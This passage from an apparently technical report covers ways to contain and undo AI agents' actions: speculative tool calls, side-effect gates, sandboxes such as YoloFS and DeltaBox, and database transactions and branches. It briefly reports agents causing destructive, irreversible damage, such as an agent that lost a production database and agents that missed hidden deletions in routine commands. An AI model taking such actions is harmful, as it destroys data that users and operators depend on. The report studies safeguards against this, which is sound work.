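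Nightingale and colleagues allowed some exceptions to strict tracking. Almost every program that writes to a disk changes the count of free blocks, so tracking that count would soon have made the whole machine dependent on every guess. They let programs see an unconfirmed count, reasoning that little outside the operating system ever reads it.

For changes to files on the server, Speculator has the server do the check. Each request lists the assumptions it depends on, such as the version number of a folder that the program has read. The server makes the change only if those assumptions hold and no earlier guess that the request depends on has failed, so other computers never see unconfirmed data. This works because one server holds the true state of every file, and Speculator assumes that a computer talks to only one server at a time. The account-removal task involves a database, a payment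 provider and a mail service, and none of them can check the versions held by the others.

In a test that unpacked, configured and built the Apache web server and then removed its files, Speculator made the standard network file system run about twice as fast on a local network. With a 30-millisecond delay, as on a long-distance connection, the file system ran 14 times as fast.

Wrong guesses seemed to add very little time. When Nightingale and colleagues made every source file in the local copy out of date, the compiling stage was still 31% faster than without speculation, compared with 30% when every file was current. Even then, only 362 of about 26,200 guesses (1.4%) failed on the local network, partly because one rollback could deal with several outdated files. The experiment therefore shows that occasional rollbacks add little time, but it didn't test what happens when a large share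 of guesses fail, as they do with agents.

### Predicting an agent's next call

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents by using two models. While a slow, capable model (the Actor) generates its answer, a fast one (the Speculator) predicts that answer. The runtime determines which call would follow from each prediction and starts those calls immediately. When the Actor finishes, the runtime checks whether it has already started the call that follows from the actual answer. If it has, it uses that call's result. Otherwise, it makes the call as usual.

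After a successful guess, the basic version doesn't guess again until the following step. At best it can therefore save every other wait, or half the total time. For a long task, the share of time saved is

s = q × p / (1 + p)

where p is the chance that at least one guess is right and q is the chance that the fast model finishes before the slow one. In chess games between two copies of GPT-5, with three guesses per move, p was 54.7%. Even an instantaneous Speculator would then save only about 35%, and the measured saving was 19.5%. Guessing several steps ahead raises the ceiling, but the later guesses depend on the earlier ones.

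The fast models correctly predicted between 22% and 38% of the calls in simulated customer service for a shop, and up to 46% in questions that required several Wikipedia lookups. Ye and colleagues don't report how much time these predictions saved, so the measured saving under lossless speculation comes from chess, where discarding a wrong guess about a move does no harm.

In another experiment, the guesses took effect immediately. A fast model changed a Linux scheduling setting every second, and a slower one overwrote it every 10 to 15 seconds. Together they found the best setting in 10 to 15 seconds, while the slow model alone took about 200. A bad value slowed the machine until one of the models replaced it, which was tolerable on a test machine. This approach would be a poor way to adjust the retention setting in the account-removal task, because a cleanup job might run before either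 model corrected a bad value.

Ye and colleagues say that speculation needs mistakes to be reversible, and they give deleting records and placing orders as examples of what can go wrong. But they also count a refund or replacement as reversing a wrong guess. These compensate for the mistake without undoing it, which is a poor fit for a method that guesses wrong about half the time or more. A shop can refund one mistaken charge a month without much trouble, but it would soon lose customers if it charged and refunded them on most of its guesses.

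A sandbox that can undo changes lets an agent's private runs include more than lookups. *AOSpec* (2026), another system for speeding up agents, uses sandboxes that can reverse file changes and program launches, so it can run tools that do these things early. It doesn't run a tool early if the sandbox can't contain the tool's effects.

### SPECMEM's side-effect gate

A runtime therefore needs a way to decide which predicted calls may run early. The obvious rule is to run a call if the prediction is very likely to be right. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule against one that ignores confidence.

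SPECMEM speeds up agents by storing each user's past tool calls. If someone asked for Google's share price yesterday and asks for Apple's today, the system retrieves yesterday's call as a draft. The main model checks the draft and accepts it up to the company's ticker symbol, so it has to write only the rest. The model corrects any errors it finds, but a wrong draft can do harm if the runtime executes it before the model has finished checking.

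To prevent this, each tool's description includes a flag for whether the tool is safe to run on a guess. A tool is marked safe if it only reads data or if the runtime can hold back or compensate for its effects. All other tools run only after the model has confirmed the call. The system still drafts those calls in advance, so it keeps that part of the speed gain. Song and colleagues stress that idempotency is the wrong test, since an idempotent deletion can still remove the wrong file.

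Song and colleagues compared three policies in simulated streams of 400 calls, with 14 unsafe tools, such as ones that transfer money or drop a database table, and 7 safe ones. The draft was always the user's previous call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user now meant something else. The researchers gave each unsafe tool a severity from 1 to 10 and added up the severities of the wrong calls. The table gives averages over five streams. Its count of correct calls excludes the 214 early runs of safe tools, which were the same under every policy.

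| Policy | Unsafe calls run early: wrong | Unsafe calls run early: correct | Total severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every accepted draft | 124 | 41 | 800 |
| Run unsafe drafts only above a confidence of 0.7 | 40 | 30 | 255 |
| Side-effect gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence threshold prevented two thirds of the wrong actions. Still, 40 of the 70 unsafe calls that passed it were wrong and irreversible, including some of the highest severity. The benefit was that the other 30 calls ran slightly faster.

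The gate's count of zero follows from its design, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because a system that never runs unsafe tools early can't make this kind of mistake. The simulation measures the gate's drawback, a delay for the 41 drafts that would have been correct. The proportion of wrong drafts depends on how the researchers built the streams and may be quite different for real users.

The stronger evidence against confidence thresholds comes from replaying drafts produced by SPECMEM's own memory, where confidence is measured by how closely a new request resembles an old one. Wrong drafts had similarity scores as high as 0.9995 out of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through between 33% and 60% of them. Wrong drafts can score this high because requests like "Delete account 4817" and "delete account 4871" are worded almost identically but delete different customers' accounts. The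 replays probably make such near misses more common than they are in practice, since the researchers created repeat requests by changing the numbers in benchmark tasks. But real requests also differ in their account numbers, amounts and dates.

The gate depends on correct labels, which apply to whole tools rather than single calls, as they do in the Model Context Protocol. Song and colleagues suggest deciding for each call as the next improvement, giving the example of a payment that is safe only if it carries an idempotency key. This example seems inconsistent with their own warning about idempotency, because the key doesn't help if the draft named the wrong recipient.

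### When running early is worth it

Similarity is a poor measure of the chance of being right, but a perfect measure wouldn't justify a threshold that is the same for every tool. Let p be the chance that the predicted action is exactly the one the agent will choose, V the value of the time saved if it is, W the cost of the wasted work if it isn't, and H the cost of any harm that the wrong action does. Compared with waiting, running early gains V with probability p and loses W + H with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average only if

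p × V > (1 − p) × (W + H)

or, solving for p, if

p > (W + H) / (V + W + H).

Ye and colleagues use a similar rule to decide how many guesses to run. They add a guess if the extra chance of a hit, multiplied by the value of a hit, exceeds the cost of running it. Their rule has no term for harm because they assume wrong guesses leave no trace. In the chess games, they approximated the rule by keeping guesses with an estimated chance of a hit above 50%.

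In two invented cases, running an action early saves two seconds of someone's time, valued at 1 cent per second, so V is 2 cents. A wrong guess wastes 0.1 cents of computing.

- *Reading a file.* A wrong read does no harm, so H is zero and the required p is 0.1 / 2.1, or about 5%. Even the weakest predictor in the customer-service test, which was right 22% of the time, is good enough.
- *Sending an email.* Suppose that wrongly telling a customer their account is closed costs $20 on average in support calls and lost business. The required p is 2,000.1 / 2,002.1, or about 99.9%.

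A 99% certain prediction falls well short of what the company needs to send a farewell email early. On average, each early email saves 1.98 cents of waiting time and causes 20 cents of harm. Across all 1,200 emails, the company saves about $24 and should expect 12 wrong emails, which cost $240 in total. When the harm is much larger than the time saved, the highest acceptable error rate is roughly V / H, which here is one in a thousand.

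To show that a predictor is this reliable, the company would need some 3,000 independent trials without a mistake, because a predictor that makes no mistakes in n trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). The emails in one batch aren't independent, since an agent that has misunderstood what "inactive" means may get hundreds of them wrong at once. The formula also adds up gains and losses as though they fell on the same person, when it is the company that saves the two seconds and the customer who gets the wrong email.

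Reducing H is usually easier than raising p. If the agent deletes the 1,200 rows in a database branch, a wrong guess only means discarding the branch, so the calculation is similar to the one for reading a file. An email can't be sent on a private copy, but the agent can still look up the addresses and write the text early. Only the sending has to wait, which adds two seconds in this example.

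## Isolating files and running processes

A private copy for a coding agent has to include most of a machine, because the agent often works outside the project folder and may start programs that keep running after the launch command ends. The copy also has to use few enough resources that it is practical to throw away after every mistake.

### Containers and virtual machines

A *container* is a group of processes to which the operating system gives a restricted view of the machine. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harness uses one. The harness starts the container from an image (a packaged set of files with the software the task needs), runs the agent's commands inside it, and removes it when the task ends. On Linux, a feature called namespaces gives the container its own files and its own list of processes, so a command that deletes everything it can find deletes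 only what is in the container.

All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A *virtual machine* runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so a process that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. This boundary is stronger, but a virtual machine usually uses more memory and starts more slowly than a container.

Neither boundary protects what the operator puts inside it. People often connect the real project folder to a container so that the agent's work survives, but the agent can then delete the real files in that folder. PocketOS could have run its agent in a container and still lost the database if the container had held the token and could reach Railway's servers.

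Starting a fresh container can also be slow. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed one that needed three Python packages. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready when the host had no copy of the image, and downloading and unpacking the part of the image with the packages took 15 of those seconds. In a separate test with one package at a time, importing the package from disk took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds, while restoring a saved process that had already imported it took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. An operator who wants a new machine for every attempt should start it from a saved state.

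### Copying everything before each command

A container alone cannot restore the state before the last command. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (December 2025), Yan tried the most direct remedy, copying the project folder before each risky command. The sandbox runs read-only commands immediately and refuses any command on a list of destructive ones. Before any other command, it copies the folder, and it restores the copy if the command ends with an error.

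Yan tested ten scenarios, half with valid commands and half with syntax errors, destructive commands or conflicting packages. The sandbox worked correctly in all 80 attempts, 20 each for read-only commands, forbidden commands, failing commands and valid changes. By the 3/n rule, 20 attempts without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 15%, and that limit is optimistic when the attempts repeat a few scenarios.

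A bigger problem is that the sandbox throws away the copy when a command ends without an error. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually succeeds, so the sandbox can't restore the folder. The list of forbidden commands is little help because it identifies commands by their wording, as did the filters that failed in 52 of the 290 reports.

In Yan's timings, installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an overhead of 39% rather than the 14.5% he reports. Copying a 250 MB folder took most of the extra 1.82 seconds. At that speed, copying a 25 GB folder would add about three minutes to every command.

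Yan also acknowledges that an HTTP request, the kind of message a program sends to a web service, "cannot be 'un-sent' via a filesystem snapshot". This limit applies to every method in this section, however fast or complete the snapshot is.

### Copy-on-write

Copying a whole folder is wasteful because a command normally changes very little of it. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that each step by agents repairing software changed, on average, about 0.005% of the stored data and 12.2% of the running process's memory.

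Copy-on-write storage avoids the waste by letting the copy and the original share everything until one of them changes. OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, does this with a read-only lower layer that holds the original files and an upper layer that starts empty. When the agent reads a file, OverlayFS looks in the upper layer first and then in the lower one. When the agent first changes a file, OverlayFS copies it to the upper layer and makes the change there. When the agent deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker in the upper layer that hides the original. Emptying the upper layer discards the agent's work.

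OverlayFS normally copies whole files, so changing one line of a 1 GB file duplicates the entire gigabyte. Some filesystems, including ZFS and Btrfs, share data in small blocks, so the same edit duplicates only a few kilobytes. Operating systems do something similar with memory. When a Linux process forks, or makes a copy of itself, the two processes share memory until one of them writes to it.

A copy-on-write copy is not a backup. Its unchanged parts exist only once, and destroying the disk that holds them destroys both versions.

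Zhong and colleagues explain why the standard tools still suit agents badly. OverlayFS copies a file to rename it, and its single upper layer mixes the changes from all the agent's commands, so nobody can undo just one command. Adding a layer for each command solves that but slows every file lookup, and in their tests OverlayFS failed at around 50 layers. A ZFS snapshot covers a whole section of the disk, so rolling it back erases other people's later work, as restoring a whole database does.

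### What Git misses

Many developers rely on Git, the version-control program, to undo an agent's changes. Git can restore any version of a file that someone has committed to it, but it has several gaps:

- It covers only files inside the repository, the folder whose history it keeps. An agent that damages the settings in the user's home directory leaves no trace in Git.
- It skips the files that developers tell it to ignore. These are often large data files, or files with passwords and keys, which nobody wants in a shared history.
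- It has no record of work that nobody has committed yet.
- It keeps the history in an ordinary folder called `.git`, inside the project. An agent that can edit the project can usually delete the history as well.

If the agent damages the local repository, users can restore it from a copy on another server that the agent has no permission to overwrite. Using Git for the rest of the disk would be slow, because Git finds changes by scanning folders and then stores its own copies of the changed files.

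### How YoloFS separates names from contents

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits on top of the existing Linux filesystem. The agent's commands run with YoloFS as their entire disk, so they can reach the real files only through it. YoloFS keeps the agent's changes in three structures.

- The *flat file store* is a folder with the contents of every file the agent has created or changed. The files in it have numbers instead of names.
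- The *override tree* is a map, held in memory, of the paths the agent has affected. Each path points to a numbered file in the store, to a location on the real disk, or to nothing if the agent has deleted it. For paths that aren't in the tree, YoloFS looks on the real disk.
- The *session journal* is a list, saved on disk, of every change to the override tree.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with a folder `a` that contains three files, `x`, `y` and `z`. The agent performs six operations:

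| Step | Operation | Journal | Override tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open `a/x` and empty it | Stage `a/x` as file 1 | `a/x` points to stored file 1, which is empty |
| 2 | Write new text to `a/x` | No entry | No change, since the text goes straight into file 1 |
| 3 | Delete `a/y` | Delete `a/y` | `a/y` points to nothing |
| 4 | Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` points to file 1, and `a/x` to nothing |
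| 5 | Create the folder `c` | Stage `c` as item 2 | `c` points to stored item 2, an empty folder |
| 6 | Move folder `a` to `c/b` | Rename `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` points to the real folder `a`, and `a` to nothing |

In step 6, the entries for `x` and `y` move with their folder. The agent now sees `c/b/y`, with the new text, and `c/b/z`. The tree has no entry for `z` because the agent never touched it. When the agent opens `c/b/z`, YoloFS follows `c/b` to the real folder `a` and finds the file there. Moving the folder therefore doesn't copy `z`, however large it is.

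The real disk still contains `a` with its three original files. Before accepting or rejecting the work, the user sees a summary showing that the folder has moved, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. The summary gives only the net result, so it omits the deletion in step 3. If the user accepts the work, YoloFS moves the real folder, removes `x` and installs file 1 as `y`. If the user rejects it, YoloFS clears the tree, the store and the journal.

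### Snapshots, permissions and commit in YoloFS

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal and incrementing a counter called the generation. Each file in the store records the generation in which the agent created it. If a command in generation 0 wrote file 1 and a command in generation 1 opens it for writing, YoloFS puts the new version in a new numbered file and leaves file 1 unchanged, a method called *generation-based copy-on-write*.

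To return to a snapshot, YoloFS replays the parts of the journal that led up to it and loads the resulting tree. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so the agent can restore them if undoing them was a mistake, and the user can see what went wrong. Rolling back in ZFS, by contrast, discards the later changes. Old snapshots don't slow YoloFS down, because it finds files using only the current tree.

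Undoing a change doesn't help once the agent has read a password, so YoloFS also controls access. Each path has one of five rules: allow everything, allow reading only, deny everything, ask before any access, or ask only before writing. A file without its own rule inherits the rule of the nearest folder above it.

Suppose the agent runs `cargo build` to build a program, and a malicious package in the project tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines. YoloFS pauses the package's script and shows the user which file it is trying to read. The user can refuse once or permanently, and YoloFS refuses automatically if the user doesn't answer within a time limit. It is much easier for the user to decide whether to allow access to the key than whether to allow `cargo build`, which looks like a routine command.

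Only the user can answer these questions, alter the rules or commit the changes. The kernel rejects such requests from the agent's processes, which it identifies by their root filesystem, YoloFS.

Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other tools, and the commit they describe puts the agent's version of each file in place. If someone else has edited one of those files since the session began, the commit can overwrite the edit. In a shared folder, the operator needs to add a check for intervening changes, as speculative execution requires.

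### How well YoloFS works

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. The harmful code was in a readable script in three tasks, behind one or more other files in five, and in a compiled program in three. The agent received a summary of the changed files after each command but was not told to look for damage.

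With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. For example, one script deleted the source folder after deploying the program, and the agent accepted this as normal for a deployment. The changes in all three were still waiting for the user's review. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user about the eleventh. OpenAI's Codex asked for permission to run the commands outside its sandbox, but its prompts didn't indicate the damage, so the researchers counted these runs as neither successes nor failures.

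The researchers deliberately kept the projects small, at 10 to 41 lines of code, to make unexpected changes easier to spot. A missing source file is conspicuous in a folder with five others, but would be much less so after a build that changes thousands of files. Eleven tasks are also too few for a precise rate. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the developers of a competing system tried YoloFS on 102 similar tasks, harm remained in 35.3% of them.

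A second test measured how often YoloFS interrupts people. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without. Its average number of interruptions per task was 0.4 with YoloFS and 0.9 without. Codex also averaged 0.4, GitHub's Copilot 1.3 and Google's Gemini CLI 2.2.

In this test a program answered every question with "allow", so the result doesn't show whether people would make better decisions. The result also excludes the review at the end of a session, which is the main task for YoloFS users. Someone who skims that review loses most of the protection and would also have missed the deleted source folder.

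YoloFS is almost as fast as the ordinary Linux filesystem. It read and wrote a 1 GB file at within 2% of the ordinary filesystem's speed, while OverlayFS was 12% to 23% slower at writing and at reading data already in memory. In a longer test that set up, edited and repeatedly built the Linux kernel, YoloFS matched the ordinary filesystem except for 3.5 extra seconds at the end, when it committed more than 100,000 files.

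### Restoring memory along with files

YoloFS restores files but not the programs that are using them. Suppose that in the account-removal task, the agent loads a file of inactive accounts into a Python session, then finds that the file is wrong and rolls the disk back to an earlier version. The open session still holds the wrong list, and the next command may act on it or save it over the restored file. Restoring only the memory causes the opposite problem, because the program's data then matches an older version of the files.

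One solution is to restart the program and repeat every command up to the snapshot. When Dong and colleagues tried this, a single restore took 14 seconds on average. Their own system, DeltaBox, which appeared in May 2026, saves files and memory as a pair. It works in four steps:

1. The agent's process finishes its current action and pauses, so that no file is half-written.
2. The process forks. The new copy shares its memory through copy-on-write, and DeltaBox freezes it as a template.
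3. DeltaBox makes the current file layer read-only and puts an empty one on top. This resembles OverlayFS, except that DeltaBox can switch layers while programs have files open.
4. To go back, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches to the old layers and forks the template. The new process continues only when both are in place.

DeltaBox also writes the memory to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the template to save space. The fork works only if the process is running a single thread (one sequence of instructions) at that moment. Otherwise, DeltaBox restores from the version on disk.

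The table compares its speed with that of other methods. Dong and colleagues measured the speeds in the last three rows on the same software-repair tasks and give approximate ranges for the rest. E2B and CubeSandbox are sandboxes built on virtual machines.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree (a second working folder) | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s | Files |
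| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | Files |
| Docker container, saved and restarted | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s | Files |
| Firecracker virtual machine snapshot | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms | Memory |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Files and memory |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | Files and memory |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms | Files and memory |

DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the language model's next answer, so saving does not delay the agent. Restoring from disk instead of from a template takes 9.3 milliseconds.

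DeltaBox is faster partly because it saves and restores only the agent's process and the task's project folder, while E2B and CubeSandbox save an entire virtual machine. As a result, a DeltaBox rollback does not undo changes elsewhere in the virtual machine, such as an edit to a system setting outside the project folder. DeltaBox also has no step for a person to review the changes, because its purpose is to let agents try many solutions quickly.

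A rollback can also leave the agent's conversation inconsistent with the restored state. The conversation still includes the results of commands whose effects have been undone, so the model may look for a file that no longer exists. If those results were deleted, the model might repeat the same mistake. Planarian, a system by Guo and colleagues, keeps the whole conversation and adds a note describing the rollback, the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts. It also restores files and memory together. State management added 1% to 3% to the time administration tasks took.

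### Choosing a method

Git is enough when the task changes only files that Git tracks, someone has committed them beforehand, and a copy of the history exists where the agent can't change it. Once the agent installs software or edits settings, the operator needs something that covers the whole disk. YoloFS suits an agent working on a person's own Linux machine if that person will review the result. A throwaway container or virtual machine is better for untrusted software, provided it holds no real credentials and the only files that need to be kept are ones someone has checked.

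If the task depends on programs that stay open, the snapshot has to include memory, and the best choice depends on how often the agent restores an earlier state. In the software-repair tests, the agent tried many alternatives, averaging about 26 saves and 28 restores per task. At E2B's speeds, these add up to 40 seconds, over 40% of the total running time. DeltaBox's restores took about a twentieth of a second in total. An operator who only wants to recover from an occasional mistake will hardly notice a half-second delay, and is better off with a snapshot of the whole virtual machine because it covers more.

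In the account-removal task, the agent's machine holds only its script and the exported list of accounts. Any of these methods could restore those two files, but the 1,200 rows and the retention setting are on a database server, so protecting them requires a private copy of the database.

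## Isolating changes to databases and configurations

The simplest private copy of a database is an open transaction. After `BEGIN`, the agent can delete the 1,200 rows and inspect the result while everyone else still sees the accounts, then run `COMMIT` or `ROLLBACK`. This is often all the isolation an operator needs for a task that takes a few seconds. However, a rollback doesn't reverse everything a transaction did, and some databases commit before anyone sends `COMMIT`.

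### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback undoes a transaction's changes to rows, but it doesn't reset the counters that number new rows. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, calls these counters sequences. The manual chapter *Sequence Manipulation Functions* explains that a number taken by a transaction stays used after a rollback so that other transactions don't have to wait to find out whether it is free. Usually the only result is a gap in the numbering.

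The function `setval`, which moves the counter to a chosen value, is more dangerous. Its effect is immediately visible to everyone and survives a rollback. Suppose the agent deletes the inactive accounts and then sets the counter back to the start to tidy the numbering. A rollback restores the accounts but leaves the counter at the start. The next customer who signs up gets a number that another account already has, and the database rejects the new account.

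The manual also recommends committing before using such a number outside the database, because a crash can erase the record that a transaction took it. An agent that emails a ticket number from an open transaction could give another customer the same number after a crash.

Triggers, which are code that the database runs automatically when a row changes, can have effects that a rollback doesn't undo. The rollback reverses a trigger's changes to other tables, but it can't reverse a call to another service, such as one notifying the mail system that an account has closed. Operators should check which triggers the affected tables have before they rely on a rollback.

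### Databases that commit schema changes at once

Databases differ most in how they handle changes to the schema, the structure of tables and columns. PostgreSQL can roll back all of them except adding or dropping a database or a tablespace (a storage location on disk). The PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* includes a session that creates a table, adds a row and rolls back, after which the table no longer exists.

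MySQL commits the open transaction whenever the session changes the schema. Its manual lists dozens of statements that have this effect, including some that don't look like changes, such as `START TRANSACTION` and `ANALYZE TABLE`, which updates statistics about a table.

Suppose the agent opens a transaction in MySQL, deletes the 1,200 rows and runs `ANALYZE TABLE` before asking for approval. `ANALYZE TABLE` commits the transaction, so the deletion is already permanent. If the approver refuses, `ROLLBACK` runs without an error but doesn't restore the rows. In MySQL's default mode, any changes the agent made after `ANALYZE TABLE` are permanent too, because each later statement committed by itself.

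| Action in an open transaction | PostgreSQL | MySQL 8.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete rows | `ROLLBACK` undoes it | `ROLLBACK` undoes it, with the default storage engine |
| Add, alter or drop a table | `ROLLBACK` undoes it | Commits at once, with all earlier work |
| Empty a table with `TRUNCATE` | `ROLLBACK` undoes it | Commits at once, with all earlier work |
| Change permissions with `GRANT` | `ROLLBACK` undoes it | Commits at once, with all earlier work |
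| Drop a database | PostgreSQL refuses | Commits at once, with all earlier work |
| Take a number for a new row | The number stays used | The number stays used |

MySQL's *Atomic Data Definition Statement Support* describes schema changes that either finish completely or leave no trace if the server stops halfway. For example, a `DROP TABLE` that names three tables removes all three or none. This protects against crashes, but despite what "atomic" may suggest, it doesn't let the user undo a change. The manual notes that "Atomic DDL is not transactional DDL," where DDL (data definition language) is the part of SQL that changes the schema. According to the PostgreSQL wiki, Oracle's database also commits when it changes a schema, while DB2 can roll such changes back.

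### Why a long transaction blocks other people

Even in PostgreSQL, an agent shouldn't keep a transaction open while it waits for a language model or a manager. After the agent deletes the 1,200 rows, other people can still read them, because PostgreSQL keeps the old versions until the commit, but nobody else can change them. If the application records each login in the customer's account row, any of these customers trying to log in has to wait until the transaction ends, which may take an hour if approval does.

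A transaction that has only read data can also stop an application. Suppose the agent reads the accounts table and leaves its transaction open. An engineer then runs `ALTER TABLE`, which needs an exclusive lock on the table and must wait for the agent's transaction to end. PostgreSQL queues every later query on that table behind the engineer's, including ordinary reads, so the whole application may stop before the agent or the engineer has changed anything.

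The third problem, a buildup of old row versions, develops more slowly. PostgreSQL regularly clears these out with a process called VACUUM, but it can't remove versions that an open transaction might still need. AWS's *Tuning RDS for PostgreSQL with Amazon DevOps Guru proactive insights* describes a warning that Amazon's cloud service issues when a session has sat idle in a transaction for more than 1,800 seconds. PostgreSQL has a timeout that ends such sessions, but it is off by default, according to the settings reference postgresqlco.nf's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout*. Turning it on protects other users, but if an approval takes an hour, a five-minute limit would discard the agent's work before the approval arrived.

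Transactions also work poorly for comparing alternatives. An agent can set a savepoint and return to it, but this discards everything it has done since, so it can't keep two versions of the cleanup side by side. If its connection drops, it loses all its uncommitted changes.

### How a database branch works

A branch avoids these locks because the agent works on a separate, writable copy. As with copy-on-write files, the copy shares its unchanged data with the original. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compares several current products, which implement this sharing in different parts of the database.

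Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL, creates branches of a database using the write-ahead log, where the database records each change before making it. To create a branch at 3 p.m., Neon marks the log's position at that time. The original and the branch share everything before the mark, and each has its own log from then on. When a query on the branch needs a page (a small block of table data), Neon can rebuild it from the shared log up to the mark and the branch's own entries after it. If an agent deletes data on the branch, the deletions appear only in the branch's log, so the branch can be discarded without affecting the original.

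Dolt, a database modelled on Git, stores tables as a tree of blocks and identifies each block by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. When an agent deletes a row, Dolt writes new versions of the block that held it and of the blocks above it, up to the root of the tree. The old and new trees share all the other blocks. A branch is a pointer to a root. Dolt can quickly list the rows that differ between two branches because it skips any part of the tree where the hashes match.

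On some filesystems, PostgreSQL 18 can also clone a database quickly and with little extra disk space, but only while nobody else is connected to the original, which makes this impractical for most live systems.

Not every product that creates branches can merge them. Neon, for example, can't merge two branches or list the rows that differ between them. To apply the agent's deletion, the company has to run it again on the live database. If the approver wants to see the affected rows, someone has to write a query to find them.

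### Measured speed and limits

Ang and colleagues found that Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Neon starts a separate computing instance for each branch, while Dolt runs all its branches in one process. Some of the difference is network delay, because the researchers ran Dolt on their own rented machine but could only use Neon as a hosted service. Neon's separate instances became an advantage as branches and changes accumulated, and Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's.

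None of the tested systems finished all five workloads within two hours. Neon's service allowed at most 20 live branches, so it completed only 25 of 100 steps in a simulated software project. These workloads involved up to 1,000 agents at once, and an operator who needs a single branch for one deletion would not reach the time limit or the branch limit. In a test with only one active branch, having more inactive branches didn't slow down reads in either system.

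In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) expect such heavy use to become normal. They report that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often, but don't give the underlying totals. They argue that databases need "multi-world isolation", in which thousands of nearly identical branches share storage without affecting one another.

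A more recent system comes closer to this. Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Git4Data*, added branches to MatrixOne, a database that never overwrites stored data. A branch there is a copied list of data files, and a deletion is a marker in a new file. They timed it on a 100 GB table whose rows each had a primary key, a value that identifies the row:

| Operation | Git4Data | Ordinary SQL |
|---|---|---|
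| Copy the table | 0.20 s, 314 KB | 114.6 s, 34 GB |
| List the differences after 1,000 row changes | 0.19 s | 316 s |
| Merge 1,000 row changes | 0.35 s | 322 s |
| Merge 1,000,000 row changes | 16.1 s | 471 s |

The ordinary SQL in this comparison scans both tables to find out what changed. An engineer with a list of the 1,000 rows could update them in far less than 322 seconds, so the advantage is greatest when nobody kept such a list. The researchers tested their own prototype, and most of them also work for MatrixOrigin, which makes MatrixOne. Still, the prototype ran 1,000 agents on separate branches in 400 seconds, while Dolt didn't finish the same workload in two hours.

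Branches that people forget to delete take up storage, because the database must keep all the old data that a branch still refers to. An operator should give each branch an expiry date.

### Merging 1,200 deletions into a live database

Ang and colleagues assume in their tests that nobody else uses the database, and Gou and colleagues timed their merges without measuring whether the results were right. In practice, the live data changes while the agent works. Suppose the company creates a branch at 3 p.m., the agent deletes 1,200 inactive accounts on it, and a manager approves the merge at 9 a.m. the next day. By then, 15 of the owners have logged in. A merge that only copies the deletions to the live database would remove those 15 accounts, which are now active.

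Git4Data uses a three-way merge, which compares the branch and the live table with the version they both came from. If only one of them changed a row, the merge keeps that change. If both changed the same row in different ways, the merge handles the conflict with one of three policies, which the operator chooses in advance. FAIL stops the merge, SKIP keeps the live row, and ACCEPT takes the branch's version.

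Whether this protects the 15 customers depends on where the company records logins. If each login updates a date in the account row, the live database has changed 15 rows that the branch deleted, so the merge produces 15 conflicts. If logins go into a separate table, the account rows in the live database haven't changed, so the merge produces no conflicts.

| Method | Accounts deleted if logins update the account row | Accounts deleted if logins have their own table |
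|---|---|---|
| Merge with ACCEPT | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Merge with FAIL | 0 | 1,200 |
| Merge with SKIP | 1,185 | 1,200 |
| Check again for logins, then delete | 1,185 | 1,185 |

SKIP gives the right result in one case only because the conflicting rows happen to be the active accounts. If a billing job had also updated the tax code on 300 of the inactive accounts overnight, SKIP would have kept those 300 as well. FAIL is safe when it detects the conflict, but it may force the company to start over many times. Fifteen logins in 18 hours is one every 72 minutes on average. If they arrive at random, even a one-hour approval has about a 43% chance of finishing without a conflict.

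Gou and colleagues list the weakness in the last column of the table as an open problem. Two changes to different rows can together break a rule that neither breaks alone. Liu and colleagues also call for new ways to reconcile branches with the live data and with one another. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes treating each cycle of exploring, executing and validating as a unit that either commits or tries again. Its validation relies partly on feedback from a language model, but an ordinary query can check a login because it is a recorded fact.

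For the account-removal task, the safest merge is therefore a short transaction that repeats the check on the live database. The company first copies the 1,200 approved account numbers into a table called `approved_removals`. In PostgreSQL, with logins in their own table, the transaction could look like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
LOCK TABLE logins IN SHARE MODE;
DELETE FROM accounts a
USING approved_removals r
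WHERE a.id = r.id
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM logins l
    WHERE l.account_id = a.id
      AND l.logged_in_at > now() - interval '1 year')
RETURNING a.id;
COMMIT;
```

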